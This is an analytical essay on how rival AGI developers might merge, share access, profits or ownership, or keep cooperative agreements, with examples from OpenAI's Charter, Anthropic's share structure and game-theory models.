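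## How could rival teams combine into one project?

A company that joins a rival no longer has a reason to cut corners to beat it. In 2018, OpenAI promised to join a rival in the right circumstances.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, dates from April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

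OpenAI explained that it feared a late race with no time for adequate safety precautions. The models of racing support the idea. In the two-team example from "Racing to the Precipice", the probability of disaster would fall from 60 percent to zero if the follower dropped out.

In the clause, OpenAI didn't specify who would judge whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, or how likely it is to succeed. By default OpenAI would decide, even though it can't inspect the rival's best systems and saying yes could cost its own shareholders a fortune. OpenAI also didn't specify whether "assisting" means lending engineers, handing over chips and model weights, or just not interfering, and the rival might not want the help.

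The clause also works badly in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could reasonably say that Anthropic isn't getting there first. Or, if Anthropic had made the same promise, both might stop and offer to help each other.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the Charter clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The cap disappeared when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the clause nearly did too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign critical of the change, notes that OpenAI's original proposal didn't mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object to the restructuring. According to Delaware News (2025), one condition of Delaware's consent was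 that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

People disagree about whether this makes the promise enforceable. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode on the restructuring, says the commitment "remains binding". *Not For Private Gain* argues that it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The more cautious reading seems right. The attorneys general could act if OpenAI abandoned the Charter altogether, but a court would struggle to enforce a promise whose specifics OpenAI has yet to work out.

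Much would depend on whether stopping counts as a safety decision. On safety and security issues, the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) allows the company's directors to consider only the mission. On other issues, they can weigh the interests of shareholders, who would lose heavily if OpenAI stopped. The nonprofit that oversees the company has a safety committee that can halt a release, but in November 2025 the two boards had the same members, with one exception. Almost all the people judging the rival would therefore be OpenAI's own directors.

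In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles without the clause, but it kept the Charter on its website, clause included. Euronews (2026) therefore went slightly too far in reporting that the company would no longer step aside. The new wording is weaker, though. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. OpenAI would then pause alongside its rivals rather than work for one of them.

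The two-year trigger may already be close, since Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers. But Anthropic and OpenAI are level, and Altman told his staff in October 2026 that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). A company that holds this view will probably not decide that a rival has met the conditions.

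### Five designs for a joint project

At the same briefing, first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman described three ways the race might end. One company could achieve recursive self-improvement first, become overwhelmingly rich and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Alternatively, the developers could remain separate companies while an international agency inspected them all, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In the third outcome, the main laboratories could merge or channel their research through one consortium that supplied models to the participating countries.

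Altman called the last of these the "Demis plan" because Demis Hassabis proposed something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for AI long ago. Altman prefers the inspection agency. According to Long Yue's *Altman Proposes Three "Endgame" Paths for AI*, a Chinese account of the briefing, Altman expects OpenAI to choose within a year which path to promote.

A joint project could take several forms. The starting times here are rough guesses from precedent:

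| Design | Who controls the system | Who pays | Who may join | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company merger | One board | Shareholders and customers | Companies that agree on a price | Months, if regulators allow it |
| Consortium of developers | Member companies, by agreed votes | Members | Companies the members admit | Months for two or three members |
| National project, like the Manhattan Project | One government | Taxpayers | Whoever the government chooses | Months, in an emergency |
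| Research body, like CERN | Member states, with one vote each | Member states, by national income | States the members admit | Several years |
| Commercial body, like Intelsat | Investors, by size of stake | Investors and customers | States that accept its terms | A year or two, if one state leads |

After OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, they approached Anthropic's Dario Amodei about combining the two companies, Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. No merger followed, and Altman was back within days. Merging would be harder now. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any change of control, and a partner would have to accept the nonprofit's rights over safety. Both companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public, which will add many owners who expect a good price.

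In a consortium, the companies stay separate and pool only what they choose, perhaps the chips for one very large training run. Two companies could start one and admit others later. But each member keeps its own researchers, who could go on building a competing system at their own company. A consortium would end the race only if its members handed over to it all their work on the most powerful systems.

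Governments can move quickly when they are frightened enough. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Britain joined under the Quebec Agreement of 1943 because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, it couldn't build a bomb alone, and the Americans thought British scientists could help with parts of the work. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, and the British had no way to make the Americans honor the agreement.

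CERN gives its members more equal control, but it took longer. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started in 1957. They joined because none could afford such machines alone and all feared losing physicists to other countries. The largest AI companies can still pay for their own training runs, so the same motive is weaker for them. It would be stronger for middle-sized countries that have no frontier developer.

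In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) propose modelling an AGI project on Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned a global system of communications satellites. They argue that AGI, like satellite communications, would mostly have commercial uses, which makes a bomb project or a physics laboratory a poor template. Intelsat's founding countries signed an interim agreement in 1964 and had a satellite in orbit the next year. Each member's share of the votes depended on its investment, so the United States began with about 61 percent. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share at 40 percent.

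Intelsat started quickly partly because its members postponed their hardest argument, which was about long-term control. Postponing that argument would be riskier with AGI, because the member in charge during the interim might not need the others by the end. America's allies also accepted American terms because the United States was far ahead in launching satellites. No AI company has a comparable lead over the others, so it isn't obvious whose terms they would accept.

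### Why teams that want a deal may still miss it

Suppose two developers, A and B, would both rather build an AGI together than race. A has more chips and B has the better model. A wants votes in the joint project to follow computing power, which would give A 60 percent of them. B wants votes to follow the quality of each company's model, which would give the 60 percent to B. With invented payoffs, A's first in each cell, their choice looks like this:

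| | B insists on computing power | B insists on model quality |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on computing power** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A insists on model quality** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Either agreement is an equilibrium, since a developer that left it would get 0. In a stag hunt, trust is enough because the players agree on which equilibrium is best. A and B prefer different agreements, so they could trust each other completely and still fail to settle on one, leaving both with 0.

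If the two teams must choose at the same time, the result is uncertain. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each team holds out for its own rule 60 percent of the time, and they fail to agree 52 percent of the time. Each team's expected payoff is 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's rule from the start.

A and B might not agree to an equal split of votes, since either may think it is contributing more. Fairness can also conflict with efficiency. If A's rule were worth 5 to A and 2 to B, and B's rule were worth 3 to each, A could argue that its rule produces more in total (7 rather than 6), and B could argue that its own is fairer. Tossing a coin between the rules in the table would give each developer an expected 2.5, and the loser would still have no reason to leave the project. But a developer that thought it had the stronger bargaining position would demand better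 odds.

The outcome depends heavily on who moves first. If A can publicly bind itself to allocating votes by computing power before B decides, B gets 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it accepts. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers agreement close to certain when one developer is clearly ahead and the other adapts. But a developer that far ahead might be able to dominate its rival without any agreement. A close race is more like the simultaneous game, in which both may bind themselves to incompatible terms before either knows what the other has done.

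Repetition doesn't reliably help either. AI developers release one model after another, so they could return to the question each time. Suppose A can accept B's rule now and get 2 in every round, or refuse for one round, get nothing, and receive 3 in every round after B gives in. A gets more in total by refusing if there are more than three rounds. But B can make the same calculation, and if both keep refusing, they go on racing.

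Once A and B agree, the model suggests that the agreement will largely enforce itself, because leaving hurts the company that leaves. But this depends on the zeros in the table. A company that had learned its partner's methods might do better alone than inside the project, which would give it a reason to leave. The partners would then need some way to stop it.

### Why it may be easier to agree early

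Companies argue less about a rule if they don't know whom it will favour. Suppose developers A and B are choosing a rule for allocating the votes they will cast in two years, and a rule is worth 3 to the developer it favours and 2 to the other. If A is 90 percent sure that it will have more chips by then, and just as sure that B will have the better model, allocating votes by computing power is worth 2.9 to A and 2.1 to B, and allocating them by model quality is worth the reverse. If both chances are 50 percent, either rule is worth 2.5 to each developer. They can then agree on one by talking, since neither gains by holding out.

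The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two further reasons why today's developers might find this easier than the AIs that succeed them. People tend to care more about avoiding a terrible loss than about making a larger gain, so they are more willing to accept an imperfect deal. Developers also don't know what the best possible deals are. The article quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who know the full range of deals go straight to tactics for getting the one they want. Those who don't know the range have to explore it together. They may miss a better deal, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate.

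By this reasoning, late 2026 is a fairly good time to negotiate, because the leading companies are nearly level and none can be sure of staying in front. But each company has unreleased models and chip orders that its rivals can't see, and it can exaggerate them to get a larger share. Every new ranking also makes the likely winner easier to predict. If one company pulls ahead, it will have less reason to agree to a rule it would have accepted a year earlier.

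### One joint system or two compatible ones

If developers only want to stop their AIs from fighting each other, they could keep their projects separate and train the AIs to bargain in compatible ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests giving the people who train the AIs the same instructions about bargaining, or agreeing on a common procedure for settling serious disputes. Developers could also agree on what counts as a good joint outcome and how an AI should punish another that departs from it. Testing the systems against each other before release would show whether these measures had worked.

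The article compares making systems compatible with building a joint one by their transaction costs, the effort of finding partners, negotiating a deal and making it work. Finding partners is easy in such a small field. Negotiation may be hard either way, because compatible systems require complicated technical standards and a joint one requires a new institution. The approaches differ more after the deal is made, since compatible systems need little supervision, whereas a joint project has to make two managements work as one. Each extra member also adds more work to a joint project than to a standard. Partial agreement is possible only with compatible systems, where developers can settle some features and leave others open.

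Rivals usually solve coordination problems by agreeing on a standard. The article reports no known case in which they merged, or built one system instead of several, just to solve such a problem. Joint projects have had other motives, such as saving money or gaining expertise. NASA couldn't raise enough money at home for the International Space Station and wanted Russia's experience of running space stations. Britain and France developed the supersonic airliner Concorde together mainly to share the cost. AI companies may likewise be more willing to merge because they can't afford the next training run than because they fear a conflict between their AIs. If the necessary know-how were split between two companies, working together might also be cheaper than poaching each other's researchers.

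One serious disadvantage of compatible systems is that a company can still gain by deploying before its rival, even if their AIs would bargain sensibly with each other. Both companies therefore have a reason to cut corners. A joint system would remove that reason by ending the race between its members.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects developers to have strong reasons for a joint system if they are few, independent of governments, and motivated by the high stakes, and is more pessimistic otherwise. The leading American companies roughly fit the first two conditions, and their leaders talk as though the third applies too. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power" and proposes shared safety standards. This position is much closer to the compatible option than to a merger.

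### How pooling can shorten the time for safety

Sharing talent and computing power helps developers build an AGI sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that partners often pool resources to beat someone else. If they deploy the system as soon as it is ready, they will have less time to make it safe.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which an independent matchmaker arranges deals between companies to share chips, data or discoveries. The matchmaker charges a fee equal to the danger that each deal adds and spends the money on alignment research. The fee works like a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which makes people pay for the harm their actions do to others.

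The model extends Tan's, in which two players may both rush to deploy an AGI at an expected loss. The value of each company's project grows at an average rate *μ*, with random ups and downs, and the company deploys when the value crosses a threshold. After *τ* years of safety research, an AGI is safe with probability 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *λ* measures how quickly safety research progresses. If *λ* is 0.5 and the research lasts two years, that probability is about 63 percent.

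A deal multiplies the combined value of two projects by *k*, and the companies share the gain equally. The threshold for deploying doesn't move, so they reach it sooner. Kapelko sets the fee at

*λ*e^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*.

The first part is the safety gained from a little more research time, *D* is the damage a disaster would do, and the last part is the time lost. Suppose that *D* is 100, a deal raises the projects' value by 10 percent, and their value otherwise grows by 50 percent a year. The time lost is then 0.4 years and the fee is about 7.4. Two projects worth 60 each would gain 12 by pooling, so they would pay the fee and keep 4.6 between them. Two projects worth 30 each would stay apart, because they would gain only 6, which is less than the fee.

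The 0.4 years looks twice as long as it should be, because the formula treats the whole gain as going to one project. Each company would deploy about 0.2 years sooner. The fee is still correct if *D* is the loss to each of the two companies, since a disaster would hit both. It covers harm to everyone else only if *D* includes that harm too.

Kapelko assumes that companies rarely pool resources on their own because it costs too much to work out which of their assets fit together, settle who owns the results and check that the other side is complying. A matchmaker that specialised in these tasks could do them more cheaply. Two companies that met through it might then cut it out of their next deal, which in the example would save each of them 3.7. If the matchmaker excluded them afterwards, each would lose 2.3 on every later deal, so a company would gain from cheating only if it expected at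 most one more deal after that. Kapelko thinks the small number of frontier developers makes exclusion a strong threat. The threat would be much weaker just before AGI, when a company might well expect its next deal to be its last.

### Whether the fees would buy enough safety

As the fees pay for more alignment research, *λ* rises. Kapelko proves that, if deals are steady and research is mostly about safety, the range in which companies deploy at an expected loss eventually disappears. If deploying costs 10 and the second company receives 20 percent of the AGI's value, the range disappears once the AGI is about 97 percent likely to be safe. To reach that level with two years of safety research, *λ* would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.7. Doubling the number of deals would shorten the wait by less than half, and by about 29 percent if safety research had begun very slowly.

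The scheme can also backfire, because some alignment research makes AI more capable. Research on how AI systems work internally, for example, may help people find dangerous behaviour but also build more capable systems. If too much of the money ends up advancing capabilities, no number of deals will let the alignment research it funds outpace them. In the stricter version of the model, if any of the money advances capabilities, a large enough increase in deals makes matters worse. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate little with general measures of AI capability, but concedes that there is no accepted way to apply this test to research on how AI systems work.

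The fee is difficult to set because nobody knows *D*. If *D* included the death of everyone on Earth, the fee would be so high that no company would make a deal. That might be the right result for safety, but it would leave the matchmaker's fund with no money for research. National projects could also ignore a voluntary scheme. The scheme has to begin well before any company is close to deploying an AGI, which may already be difficult.

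The companies Kapelko describes remain rivals even while they share resources, so if sharing lets them deploy sooner, they do. Fully merged companies could instead spend the time saved on safety. If pooling cut their work from two years to 1.6, they could spend about five months on safety and still finish as early as they would have without merging. This would be much easier if no one outside the merger was close behind.

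## How could a leader share access, ownership or profits without merging?

Rivals that stay separate have less reason to race if coming second still leaves them well off. In the racing models, *e* measures how much a developer minds losing, and developers take more care when *e* is low. A leader can lower *e* by sharing its system, profits or ownership, provided its rivals believe during the race that it will keep sharing after it wins.

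### Selling use of the system

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

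Fable costs $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a user sends and $40 per million that the model writes. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, software flags risky requests and usually passes them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

The company reached this arrangement in stages. In April 2026 it gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version with safeguards followed less than three months later. A delay like this can give software makers time to fix flaws before criminals have a tool for finding them. Its short length also shows that a company with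 close competitors is unlikely to keep its best product off the market for long.

Paid access benefits the public a lot, and competition probably helps by lowering prices. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the version before it, and a leader without rivals would have little reason to cut its price. Paid access gives rivals less security, because a developer that lost the race could buy access only on the winner's terms. Access can also fail without any hostility. Fable's product page lists an apology to customers for making Fable 5 unavailable, followed by a notice that it was back.

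Rivals would most want access to AI that can do AI research, which is also the ability the leader has most reason to keep for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's stock market filing to mean that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it will lose to its rivals. A company can hold that view and still sell its current model to everyone, so selling access does little to weaken the motive to race.

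### Releasing the model itself

If the leader released its AGI for anyone to download, rivals wouldn't have to fear losing access. But Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that releases on the way to AGI can make the race more dangerous. He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Releasing a model's weights goes further, because it also saves rivals the cost of training.

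Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, since more people could use the technology at little cost. He was more worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader then loses its place if it pauses to finish safety work, some of which may be impossible until the rest of the AI exists, or if its safe AI runs a hundred times slower than a rival's unsafe one.

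The two-team racing model shows when openness would help. The leader's safety level is *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead and *e* measures how much worse the loser does than the winner. With *D* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.5, the safety level is 0.8 and the probability of disaster is 20 percent. If the leader publishes its methods and its lead falls to 0.1 while *e* stays the same, the probability rises to 80 percent. Bringing it back to 20 percent would require *e* to fall to 0.125, so that the loser does almost as well as the winner. Sharing the finished AGI might reduce *e* that much, but sharing the steps towards it shrinks the lead and still leaves most of the prize to whoever finishes first.

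Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for favouring it. It is unclear who would gain instead. If computing power becomes the main constraint, influence will go to governments and companies that are already rich. But openness helps small groups if only one more idea is needed, since they could add it to everything others had published. Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, because AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

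Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards because they were blocking too many harmless requests. It could do this because every request passes through computers it controls. If it had released the weights and then found the safeguards too weak, people with copies could have kept the old version or removed the safeguards.

Bostrom preferred a narrower kind of openness, in which a developer publishes its safety methods and lets outsiders supervise its plans and goals. This gives rivals some reassurance about what the leader intends without helping them catch up.

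### Promising away extreme profits

A leader could keep its technology and give away some of its profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. A company would make this promise before it had a serious prospect of such profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way between taxing AI companies and leaving them to give voluntarily.

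The clause works like an income tax, except that its brackets depend on the size of the world economy. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion:

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
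| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the company always keeps more when it earns more.

The promise is cheap if the company makes it early, because the payments are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of owing this amount every year from 2060. They put the expected cost at $649 million, discounting future costs by about 10 percent a year. That is roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (A rate of exactly 10 percent gives about $1 billion, which doesn't change the argument.) If the chance were 20 percent and the payments would begin in five years, the expected cost would be about $670 billion, with the other numbers unchanged.

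The timing also affects whether the promise is legal. American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts let them make donations that might plausibly benefit it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause as it would stock options, by its expected cost when the company signs. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later earned him over $5.3 billion. That was many times the $100 million at which investors had valued the whole company earlier that year, but the grant was reasonable given what anyone knew then. By the same reasoning, the legal case for signing weakens as a windfall becomes more likely.

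A company that earns money only from AI is still far from owing anything. The world now produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so payments would begin at a little over $100 billion of annual profit. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to figures Mowshowitz cites, so its profit for the quarter was less than $2 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from older businesses such as advertising, so it might already owe 1 percent of the part above the threshold. That would be a small sum, but investors now buy AI shares in the hope of enormous profits, so they would consider the promise costly.

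O'Keefe and colleagues accept the objection that taxing the windfall might be better, but a windfall clause needs only one company's consent, and its money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. They are more worried about evasion. A company could use clever accounting to reduce its reported profit, or refuse to pay once it was powerful enough. Racing might also postpone the payments. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, and a company that keeps spending its income this way may report little profit until the race is over.

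Even if the winner paid in full, the clause would barely affect the race. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, racing alone stops being attractive only if the lone racer loses more than 40 percent of its winnings. A company would owe that much under the clause only if its profits exceeded about 32 percent of world output. The money also goes to humanity in general, so a losing developer gets no special compensation. The clause is much better suited to helping people who lose their jobs to AI, which was one of its original purposes.

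### Opening AGI companies to the world's investors

Shares in the winner can compensate the loser directly. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies building AGI sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including those of rival powers, while the home government regulates safety. In a preface to a later version, he calls this "basically the status quo" and says he isn't strongly convinced it is the best model. The model's main practical advantage is that stock markets and property law already exist, whereas a body like CERN or Intelsat requires a treaty.

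The companies could have several classes of shares that earn the same profits but carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A. The other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to the founders. Investors from any one country might be limited to owning 20 percent of the company in total. If there were one Class C share for every 999 Class A shares and no Class B shares, the Class C holders would have just over half the votes but only a thousandth of the profits.

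Foreigners will invest only if they trust the home government (presumably the American one) not to seize the company when it becomes valuable. To reassure them, Bostrom suggests public pledges, treaties, and keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. He also expects politicians and rich people who own shares to oppose a seizure out of self-interest.

His most unusual suggestion is a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. Stopping the company would take six countries withholding their messages, so no country could do it alone.

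The home government could still ban unsafe products or halt development, but it would be hard to say when such regulation amounts to seizure. A two-year ban on training new models could destroy much of a company's value, and its investors might well call that a seizure.

Bostrom describes two versions and doesn't choose between them. In the first, governments help one company get far ahead by subsidising it, obstructing its competitors and letting it buy them. This is a merger with a wider group of shareholders, and the arguments about a single project apply to it. The second keeps several companies, which is closer to the present situation. Investors could buy shares in all of them and profit whichever company won.

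Owning part of a rival reduces the motive to race. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing, so *e* is 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the probability of disaster in the two-team model is 80 percent. If each developer's owners also held 20 percent of the other, the winner's owners would get 80 and the loser's 20. That would lower *e* to 0.75 and the probability of disaster to 73 percent. With holdings of 40 percent, *e* would be a third and the probability of disaster 40 percent. A stake at Bostrom's limit would therefore help only a little.

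A stake in the leading company would help even less between states, which race for security as well as money. Bostrom concedes that a stake in an American company would not be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects. He thinks it might make those projects smaller or less urgent, and might persuade the rivals to stop if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

### Would world share ownership be fairer than a national project?

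Bostrom also argues that open investment would spread the gains more equally than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

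Bostrom points out that assuming Americans have equal stakes favours nationalisation. His figure for share ownership is much less certain because nobody has measured it properly. He started from the coefficient for all wealth, 0.89, and raised it slightly because shares are more concentrated than other wealth.

A simple calculation suggests he may not have raised it enough. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own shares, and the coefficient among those owners is *g*, then the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − *p*(1 − *g*). If one person in five owns shares and *g* is 0.8, the result is 0.96, the same as for the nationalised project. To get 0.91 with the same *g*, 45 percent of humanity would have to own shares, directly or through pension funds. These inputs are guesses too, but they show the difference between the two models could easily disappear.

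The comparison also depends on shares in an AGI company being as widely held as shares in general. Founders, employees and early investors own much of such a company before the public can buy any of it. Later buyers pay a price that already includes much of the expected profit, so they might not gain, whereas citizens of a country that nationalised AGI would get a stake for free. Open investment therefore protects people who can afford shares from being left out, but does little for anyone else unless governments or charities buy shares for them.

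Taxes could change the result in either direction. Bostrom expects them to favour open investment, because many governments would tax their citizens' gains and spend the money on public services. But an American national project could also share its profits abroad if Congress chose to.

Bostrom's largest omission is control. He applies the comparison to influence as well as money, but the coefficient for share ownership measures influence only when every share has the same number of votes, a condition his own Class C shares would not meet. He does mention that three asset managers cast about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies, and compares this to voters delegating power to politicians. His case is stronger on geography, since a national project would formally exclude 95.8 percent of humanity, while open investment would exclude nobody by nationality.

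### Who profits from Anthropic, and who controls it

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for ordinary investors, as Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports. This brings the company closer to Bostrom's model in who can profit from it, but hardly at all in who controls it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares, of which these four matter most:

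| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on almost everything |
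| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

Anthropic's co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, an estimate based on the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares being about 5 percent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of these shares, which would leave the founders with about 2 percent of the company and just over half the votes. Control is much more closely tied to money at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has a claim on about 42 percent of the profits and casts more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

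The fund and the founders' pledges cover about 13 percent of the company. Unlike the windfall clause, they don't depend on extreme profits. Until annual profits pass about 1.3 percent of world output, the fund's 5 percent alone is worth more than the clause would pay. But Anthropic runs the fund, and the founders will choose where their gifts go.

The trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, and the trustees' share gives them no claim on profits. It may be weaker than it looks, because Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The precedents aren't encouraging either. Fortune (2026), reporting on a Harvard Law School paper, counts only three companies, including Anthropic, that have ever given guardians of a mission power over investors. Of the other two arrangements, one failed badly and the other broke down once.

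Public shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's directors for giving up revenue for safety, which could help the company slow down. The same protection could equally help founders who decide to race. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as suggesting that it won't pace its development alone. Google, a rival, owns a stake in Anthropic and would profit if Anthropic won, but it is still competing hard.

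Shareholders who own similar stakes in all the leading developers have the least reason to want a race. They gain little when one company overtakes another, and a disaster would hurt all their investments. At Anthropic, however, such investors can decide a vote only when most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' votes are then split in the same proportions as the public's.

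## What would make an agreement among developers hold?

A company with a stake in a rival, or a claim on its profits, loses less if that rival wins the race, but it may still do better by winning. Developers that want to slow down would therefore need an agreement that each of them finds worth keeping even when able to cheat in secret.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make a company more likely to do its safety work when rivals might skip theirs. The table gives an example of each. The trust example comes from Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and the others come from *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's companion post to the Askell paper.

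| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful | In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all are careful | At Risk Salon events, staff who fight fraud at different companies discuss their methods |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if a rival is careless | Electronics makers must use lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a rival that keeps using lead can't undercut them there |
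| Low advantage | A careless company gains little if its rivals are careful | A maker of non-standard USB connectors would find that they fit almost nothing |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if all are careless | After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect their own plants |

In the first section's stag hunt, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Improving any one of the last four factors by one point lowers that threshold to one half. For example, a careful developer with a careless rival might get a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

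Trust can also grow or collapse by itself, since a company that sees a rival trusting it less has reason to trust that rival less. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up to one another in small steps, so that no company has much to gain by cheating at any one step.

Solder and connectors are easier cases than AI, because a carelessly built AI fits into customers' software as well as a careful one and may reach the market sooner. Exposure is the hardest factor to improve, because no standard protects a careful company from a rival's AI that has escaped control. The nuclear institute is a closer comparison. Askell and colleagues note that it is generally considered more successful than a similar chemical industry scheme, possibly because a government regulator works with it and can impose penalties.

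### How soon the others must find out

A company that expects to deal with its rivals for years has another reason to keep its word, because they can punish it later. Suppose each company gets *c* a month while they all keep the agreement. A company that cheats gets *d* a month until the others find out, which takes *k* months. After that, they all race and each gets *p* a month. Each company values next month's payoff at a fraction δ of this month's.

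Keeping the agreement forever is worth *c*/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth [*d*(1 − δ^*k*) + *p*δ^*k*]/(1 − δ), so keeping the agreement is at least as good if

*c* ≥ *d* − δ^*k*(*d* − *p*), which rearranges to δ^*k* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

With the payoffs from the first section's prisoner's dilemma, *c* is 3, *d* is 5 and *p* is 1, so the fraction on the right is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the agreement holds when discovery takes six months (0.9^6 is 0.53) but fails when it takes seven (0.9^7 is 0.48).

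Racing forever after one violation is a harsh punishment, and disastrous if the accusation was mistaken. Askell and colleagues point out that some forgiveness can stop an error or misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. A milder punishment may be enough if cheating is discovered quickly. A company that cheats for one month gains 2, then loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 3.4, over two months of racing. The companies could then return to the agreement.

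### Why agreements weaken as AGI gets closer

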